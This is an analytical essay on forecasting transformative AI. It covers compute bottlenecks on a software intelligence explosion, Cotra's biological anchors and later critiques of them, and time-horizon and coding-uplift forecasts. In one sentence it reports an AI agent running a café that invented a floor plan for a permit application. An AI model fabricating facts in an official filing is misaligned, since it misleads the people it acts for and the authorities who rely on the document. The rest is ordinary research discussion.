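A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* replies that researchers first found three of the largest advances using around 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. The three are the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of what it has read. An improvement that is worth much more in a large model can still be detected in a small one if researchers know how to extrapolate. This is a good reply, but many other ideas also looked promising in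 small models, and researchers may have needed large runs to learn which ones to keep.

Algorithms that researchers can find with little compute may still be useless without large training runs. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider the formula C = min(A, T) × T, in which C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. When A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability stays at T² until training compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which gives this idea some support.

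But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. We can't judge from past progress how well they would succeed, because the companies with the most researchers have never had to depend on finding such methods.

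### Why the limit may be loose

Davidson accepts that compute may limit AI research to some degree. He thinks the elasticity most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, so he and the sceptics mainly disagree about the maximum speed of progress. Epoch AI has used 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, to suggest that an explosion would soon end. Estimates from across the economy imply that the maximum speed of AI software progress is between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

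He argues that AI research has options that a washing machine factory lacks. Researchers with plenty of time can run smaller experiments, which have no obvious equivalent in the factory, and extrapolate from them. They can also choose and design experiments more carefully, stop a run as soon as it looks unpromising, and optimise every part of the software.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so if training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs matter, and that these need more compute as the largest runs grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute.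 If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

This is strong evidence against a hard limit but weaker evidence against a partial one, because extra staff may have made up for the missing experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the number of employees at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year.

The economic estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas in a software intelligence explosion it would change by several orders of magnitude. The estimates cover adding more workers but not making workers smarter. In one survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. These are fair reasons to distrust a figure like 0.7 for AI research, but they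 don't lead to a better one. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times the current pace is implausible, based largely on thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to researchers.

A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that both sides make a mistake. The formula caps how much AI progress can speed up relative to today, so it relies on an assumption about whether labour or compute is scarcer now. If the world's only AI researcher were Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as an ordinary employee but has all of today's compute, someone could use the same formula to "prove" that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about 30 times as fast as Bob alone. The answer therefore depends on the starting point, and nobody has measured whether labour or compute is scarcer at AI companies today.

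AI researchers' own guesses suggest that compute limits their progress only loosely. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, researchers said that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress 40% more slowly. If the pace of research is proportional to a power of compute, the exponent is only about 0.22. But none of them had experienced such a cut, and they could still benefit from other people's experiments, which a whole industry couldn't do if all its compute were cut.

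Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defined it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. He expected compute limits to matter little in the early stages but thought they might matter a lot in later ones.

### Human learning as a guide to what software could gain

Even with unlimited labour, software can't improve forever. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use the human brain to estimate how much it could improve. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and then runs about as efficiently as a human expert. Training could therefore become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the estimated 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime. Both figures are uncertain, so Davidson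 and Houlden allow for an efficiency gain of anywhere from 100 to a million times.

They then ask how much better than a person a learner could be:

- By the Chinchilla rule of 20 data points per parameter, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses learns from far too little. They count only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, one a second. A better balance of size and data might save a factor of between 10 and 100,000.
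- An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day learning things relevant to the job, and probably much less. Training on relevant material alone might save another factor of three to ten or more.
- Most of what people study could be better explained, and the brain's learning algorithm might also have room for improvement.

They put the total possible gain at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, including the gap between AI and human learning. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this would be worth 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

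The comparison with a human lifetime is the stronger part of the estimate, because people do learn that efficiently. But if that efficiency comes partly from evolution, finding an equally good learning method might take a great deal of compute for experiments.

Estimates of the gains beyond human learning are mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden say. Applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain is especially doubtful, since children learn language from far fewer words than the rule would require.

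Room for improvement also doesn't guarantee fast improvement. In their model, progress accelerates if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the quality of the software. They start from 1.4 doublings, measured in computer vision, and raise this to about 4 to allow for gains in ability and better training after the main phase. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the compute for experiments would stop growing and ideas would get harder to find. Leaving out either upward adjustment would bring the result below one, and progress would slow down. They also assume an elasticity of exactly one, which rules out a ceiling. Their estimate of a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one therefore depends heavily on judgement.

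### Has AI begun to speed up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues worked out in September 2026 how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or more people. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method Ho, Denain and colleagues developed for putting many benchmarks on one scale. Three numbers have to multiply to more than one:

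1. The return to research is about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year.
2. The effect of AI's ability on research, u, is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index.
3. The effect of better algorithms on ability is about 6.5, because the index rises by 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7.

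The condition is 1 × u × 6.5 > 1, so u has to be greater than about 0.15, which means each point would have to make research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

To see how close AI companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's report that its staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the work people do, which is just one input to research.

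The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If software now improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

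The companies' own measures show AI doing more of the work:

| Self-reported measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic: how often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| OpenAI: share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | 100 times as large in July 2026 as six months earlier |

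Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures, two of which Anthropic published in *When AI builds itself*. None of them measures how much faster algorithms improve. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures the company's inputs, not its results. That figure does show that AI labour also uses chips, so a company with a fixed supply of them has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments.

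METR ran a more direct test on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the volunteers had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of work. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it.

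The agents found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. Experiments on a model this small need little compute, so a shortage of good ideas probably limited the agents before compute did. More capable agents might find further improvements, and only then would it become clear whether compute is the next limit.

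*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. A company could settle much of it by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

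## Turning a compute requirement into a date

Forecasters who begin with a compute requirement all turn it into a date in roughly the same way:

1. They choose a requirement, R, which is the training compute the milestone would take with the methods of some base year.
2. They project the effective compute, E(t), that a developer could afford for one training run in each year t.
3. They find the first year in which E(t) reaches R.
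4. They repeat this for every value of R they consider possible. The probability that the milestone is affordable by year t is the share of those values, weighted by probability, that lie at or below E(t).

Cotra spreads each anchor over many orders of magnitude, so the probability rises smoothly. If she had put each anchor's whole weight on its median, the probability would jump to 25% in the year when effective compute passed 10³¹ FLOP, with 5% from the lifetime anchor and 20% from the short-horizon one.

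### What Cotra thought developers could afford

In Cotra's model, effective compute grows for three reasons, which Epoch AI summarises:

- **Software.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, a gain of 1.26- to 1.41-fold a year. Each anchor has its own limit on the total gain.
- **Prices.** The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, a gain of 1.32-fold a year, and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
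- **Spending.** After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Cotra based this cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

She began the projection in 2025 because she expected an unusually fast build-up before then. She started from a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI used about a quarter more than that for Grok 4, released in 2025, so her forecast of physical compute was close for the first five years.

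### A simplified crossing

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, one line gives the date:

years after 2020 = log(R / 10²³) / log(g)

Here 10²³ FLOP is a round figure for GPT-3's training run, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra expected g to be 3.6, while Epoch AI's later data give 10.7. (Epoch AI's estimate for physical compute alone also happens to be 3.6.)

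The medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, so R / 10²³ is 3 × 10¹¹, and the logarithm of that is 11.48. Dividing 11.48 by log 3.6 (0.556) gives 20.6 years, and dividing it by log 10.7 (1.029) gives 11.1 years.

| Requirement in FLOP | Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| 10³¹ | Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
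| 3 × 10³⁴ | Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| 10³⁷ | Long horizon (Epoch AI's median) | 2045 | 2034 |
| 10⁴¹ | Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, every extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by 1.8 years. At 10.7-fold, the delay is slightly under a year. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, but at the faster rate their dates are less than 13 years apart. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* doubts that her arguments should narrow anyone's uncertainty by much, given how wide her range is. That criticism is fair, though the range in years depends on how fast compute grows.

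Constant growth also ignores Cotra's caps and the slower growth she expected after 2025. To include them, we can start from her 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and halve the software requirement every 2.5 years. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches the cap in about 2042. After that, spending grows only with the economy, at 3% a year, and effective compute grows 1.8-fold a year. It meets a requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in about 2047 instead of 2041, and one of 10³⁷ in about 2057 instead of 2045. These dates fit her published median of 2050 much better than the constant-growth dates do.

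### Correcting a 2025 run for better software

Cotra's anchors are in FLOP used with 2020 methods, so a direct comparison makes a 2025 training run look too small. We correct for this by multiplying the run's compute by five years of software gains. The table shows the results for Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at three of the rates of software progress that researchers have estimated.

| Software gain per year | Gain over five years | Equivalent FLOP with 2020 methods |
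|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 3.9 × 10³⁰ |
| 16-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 5.2 × 10³² |

At threefold growth, the run is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP and about 1/80 of the short-horizon anchor's median. At sixfold growth, it is within a factor of three of the short-horizon median. At 16-fold growth, it is about 50 times the short-horizon median and one-sixth of the genome anchor's median.

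The last row is the least believable, because 16-fold is a rate for catching up to the frontier rather than advancing it. The other two rows are evidence against the lower part of Cotra's range. If a run equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP didn't produce transformative AI, the lifetime anchor's median was too low, at least with the methods xAI used. The sixfold rate would also cast doubt on nearly half of the short-horizon anchor's distribution.

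Even the threefold correction may be too large. Cotra's requirement assumes software that researchers could design within two to five years of 2020, so it already includes some of these gains. In addition, researchers measured the gains on language benchmarks, and methods that save compute there may save less on the skills AI still lacks.

### Which inputs failed

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, and in 2025 John Crox checked its inputs against Epoch AI's data. Scott Alexander used Crox's figures to audit Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation. They made a smaller error by leaving out the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was underestimating software progress. They expected software to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI estimates that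 it improved by 200%.

The simplified formula supports him. With 3.6-fold growth in effective compute, including 1.3-fold growth from software, the medium-horizon date is 2041. Correcting only physical compute moves the date to 2037, and correcting only software moves it to 2032.

Crox compares actual growth of about 12-fold a year with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model, while Alexander compares 10.7-fold with 3.6-fold. Both multiply growth in physical compute by three to account for software, so their figures for actual growth differ only because Crox puts physical growth at fourfold or more a year and Alexander puts it at 3.6-fold.

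The figures for expected growth are further apart. Crox's 2.5 comes from the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, where the world economy grows 1.03-fold a year, the share of it spent on chips 1.19-fold and the share of chips used for training 1.55-fold. Multiplied together, these give 1.9-fold growth a year. Better software and slowly improving hardware account for the rest. Dividing Alexander's 3.6 by 1.3 to remove the contribution of software leaves 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. That is between the fourfold growth Cotra expected before 2025 and the 1.9-fold growth she expected afterwards, so it looks like an average of the two periods. Crox's lower figure better matches the long-run assumptions of both models.

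A more important omission is that Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers, without mentioning that Crox had made two changes. Faster growth alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² alone moved it to 2032. Together the changes gave late 2028, and Crox's final estimate of about 2030 allows for slower growth later in the decade.

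To get the lower requirement, Crox guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and put them at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. He then used Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes a millionfold increase. The first guess has little effect on the result, since starting from 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement only to 5 × 10³². The millionfold assumption matters much more, and there is little direct evidence for it. So Alexander is right that Cotra's software input was badly wrong, but a date of 2030 also depends on a lower estimate of the compute required.

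### The critics and Cotra's own revisions

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. This objection is partly valid for her original inputs. If compute prices had stopped falling in 2025, the medium-horizon date in the year-by-year version above would move from 2047 to about 2066. The assumption matters much less at recent growth rates, where removing a 1.4-fold yearly improvement in hardware from 10.7-fold growth delays the simplified date by only two years, from 2031 to 2033.

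In passing, nostalgebraist also pointed out that the software forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra said she had spent less time on it than on any other main input. Alexander thinks this input turned out to matter most.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had also expected faster software progress, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price and software trends instead of distributions. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the medium-horizon date is 2037 if software improves 1.3-fold a year, 2033 if it improves 2.1-fold and 2027 if it improves tenfold. Cotra spread her uncertainty about the requirement over many orders of magnitude but left out uncertainty about the software trend, which can move the date by about ten years.

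Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work in machine learning, rather than to match her virtual human, because AI could then speed up its own development. If human developers would need ten years to produce an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

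The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra still saw little evidence that developers could cheaply train a model to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. But she now thought the first transformative systems might not need that ability, because a model trained on a lot of code could speed up AI research without it.

A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* replied that human labour may not be what limits AI research. Some of the surprising benchmark results that had shifted Cotra's timelines came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques and a massive amount of compute. Even with the humans removed entirely, the commenter wrote, "the computers still only go as far as they go." This is the same dispute about research compute, and Cotra's revised date depends on its outcome.

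Another reader, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, cited the same post to dispute Alexander's diagnosis. Cotra had listed about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply a faster rate of software progress. Like Crox, she got an earlier date partly by lowering the compute requirement.

### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

Cotra treated software and hardware progress as steady trends, whereas Davidson's model makes them depend on how much research people and machines do. The model takes its compute requirement from the biological anchors, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods. It also adds a second quantity, the *effective FLOP gap*, which is the difference in effective compute between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

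Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000, which would take about four years to cross at 10.7-fold growth per year. But by then AI would be helping with the research. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make the research about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. In his simulations, automation shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5.

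There is evidence for both a small gap and a large one. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human work, a threefold increase in model size might be enough to cross the gap, and under the Chinchilla law that requires only about ten times the training compute. But AI's abilities are more uneven than an animal's. AI might use its speed and memory to do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest, in which case the gap could be far larger than a factor of 10,000.

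Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Alexander reports that the date moved from 2053 to 2043 when Davidson added AI's contribution to its own development. Epoch AI's GATE, a later economic model of AI automation, also takes its compute requirement from the biological anchors and lets AI speed up research, and it gives 2034 with median settings.

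### Setting the requirement without the brain

The AI Futures Project thinks there is now better evidence about the requirement than any comparison with the brain. Its model of December 2025 uses METR's time horizons, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The first milestone is the *automated coder*, which the group now defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The procedure goes like this:

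1. Extend the trend in time horizons as effective compute grows.
2. Guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need.
3. Read off the effective compute at which the trend reaches that length.
4. Project effective compute, allowing for AI's help with research and for slower growth in chips, money and staff, and find the year in which it gets there.

The model still projects compute as Cotra did, but without any biological anchor. In most of its simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI. The model also allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. The argument for this is that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches.

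A rough version of the calculation needs only METR's figures. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. If an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, that takes 7.4 more doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in the summer of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses the same doubling time and a one-year horizon but requires an 80% success rate, which would make the date later. The forecasting model's accelerating trend and AI's help with research would make it earlier.

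In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months earlier. The change came partly from newly tested models, which had continued the fast trend, and partly from Kokotajlo's judgement. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he reduced the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. With the horizon doubling every four months, that brings the date forward by about six months. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

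#### What the time horizons measure

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives several reasons for caution about METR's trend. The tasks are cleanly specified software problems. The people METR times are new to the code, and someone who knew it well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time.

The first problem matters more than the second. Dividing every horizon by ten delays a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace, but no number of doublings on clean tasks guarantees success on messy ones. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI agent manages. The agent hired baristas and arranged the electricity, but it invented a floor plan for a permit application, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On a new benchmark of month-long office projects, the best model fully completed about 3%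 of the tasks. Wiblin says nobody has a measure of whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones.

The forecasters came to doubt that any particular horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In the summer of 2026, they added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

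Present uplift is hard to measure, but a lower value delays the date only moderately. If it were 1.2, the trend would need 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and would reach an uplift of 20 in 2029. The doubling time is a bigger worry. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, but they record how much faster employees feel they work. Time horizons, uplift and revenue aren't independent checks on the date, because Kokotajlo chose the threshold for each and assumed in all three cases that recent rapid growth would continue. He still found it reassuring that they gave nearly the same date.

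### Current forecasts

These dates belong to different milestones, and some of the milestones are much harder than others.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | AI research that needs no people | About 10% by the end of 2026 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | AI research that needs no people | Plausible in 2028, possibly mid-2030s |
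| Crox, 2025 | AI able to do all economic tasks | About 2030 |
| GATE, median settings | AGI | 2034 |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 survey | The same for every occupation | Median 2116 |

An automated coder falls well short of human-level AI. The AI Futures Project has a separate milestone for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it later. Its latest forecasts assume that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, so they would be too early if a government or company deliberately slowed down.

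Cotra, who has since joined METR, revised her expectations within months. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called this much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI would reach a milestone in 2026 at which a company could fire its whole technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. She thought this far more likely within three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out in 2026. In January she had also given a 5% chance that AI would outperform top human experts by the end of 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence.

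The survey of academics gives the latest dates, but its two medians are hard to reconcile. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the medians for the two are 69 years apart. The answers also varied greatly with whether respondents were asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. These inconsistencies suggest that many researchers had no settled view.

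There are better reasons to expect a later date. Wiblin thinks people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years disagree mainly about four things:

- how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people
- whether it still lacks something essential, such as learning from few examples
- whether training on checkable tasks also improves it at other work
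- whether a shortage of compute would keep research slow even after AI had automated it

Evidence from 2026 moved his forecast about a year earlier, but he still sees a real chance that progress will take until the mid-2030s. Lifland's forecast from late 2025 was also skewed toward later dates, with a median of mid-2032 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085. Brendan Halstead, who works on the same model, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by the start of 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

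### Can compute keep growing?

All the early dates assume that compute will keep growing fast for at least a few more years, but power, chips and money each limit how long that growth can last.

#### Power

Training Grok 4 in 90 days at a quarter of peak speed would take about 260,000 chips like Nvidia's H800. At 700 watts each, they would draw 180 megawatts, not counting cooling. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP is 200 times larger and would draw about 36 gigawatts on the same type of chip, or 3% of US generating capacity. The actual draw should be lower because newer chips need less energy per operation, and developers can spread a run over several sites.

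Crox estimates that energy becomes a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach that size in 2029. He expects chip production and a shortage of data to limit training at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which the same trend reaches in 2031, and communication delays between chips to limit it at around 10³¹ FLOP, in 2033.

#### Chips

The world's supply of AI compute has been roughly tripling each year, but according to Wiblin the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. AI companies have made up part of the difference by taking production away from phones, games and ordinary computers. By 2030 they will be using a huge fraction of the world's chip and memory production, and after that they can't grow this way. Wiblin expects progress to slow then unless something new turns up.

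The shortage already affects prices. The cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, somewhat faster than Cotra assumed. But the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Cheaper computation is not a reliable source of growth while demand exceeds supply this much.

#### Money

Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and thinks the data centres will have to bring in about that much revenue every year to pay off. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to be taking in over $200 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. So investors have some reason to continue, though they are betting on several more years of extraordinary growth.

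Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP looks generous because it applies to a single training run. Crox later noted that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on compute in 2024, about 17 times as much. At that ratio, a company whose largest run cost 1% of GDP would spend about 17% of GDP on compute. Developers would have to put a much larger share of their compute budget into one run to get near her cap.

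#### What a slowdown would do to the dates

The effect of a slowdown depends on how much compute is required. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2030, when it reaches the equivalent of 2 × 10³³ FLOP used with 2020 methods. After that, physical compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, about the pace of Moore's law. Software efficiency might keep growing threefold a year, or its growth might slow to 1.5-fold because researchers no longer get ever more compute for experiments.

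| Requirement in FLOP | No slowdown | Only physical compute slows | Software slows too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10³⁴ | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10³⁷ | 2034 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2042 | 2054 |

A slowdown in 2030 pushes the date back by at most three years if the medium-horizon anchor is about right, but can push it back by more than a decade if the requirement is much higher. In the last column, each further factor of ten in compute takes about three years, so the date would again depend heavily on which anchor was right.

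The slowdown could also start sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable one from 2027. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted that compute growth would start slowing about four years later, around the time when AI could reliably do month-long tasks. In the short run, though, progress has sped up. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier expectation that progress would be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and predicts it will be a decent amount faster.

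A limited boom also explains an odd feature of Cotra's 2022 forecast. Readers pointed out that her probability of transformative AI rose by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by one point a year until 2050. Cotra answered that developers could raise spending quickly because it was still low, but would find this much harder once they were spending tens of billions of dollars on training. If transformative AI hadn't arrived by then, each further year would add less compute and so less chance of reaching it. One reader accepted this but thought such a sharp drop at 2040 would require her to be very sure when the boom would end.
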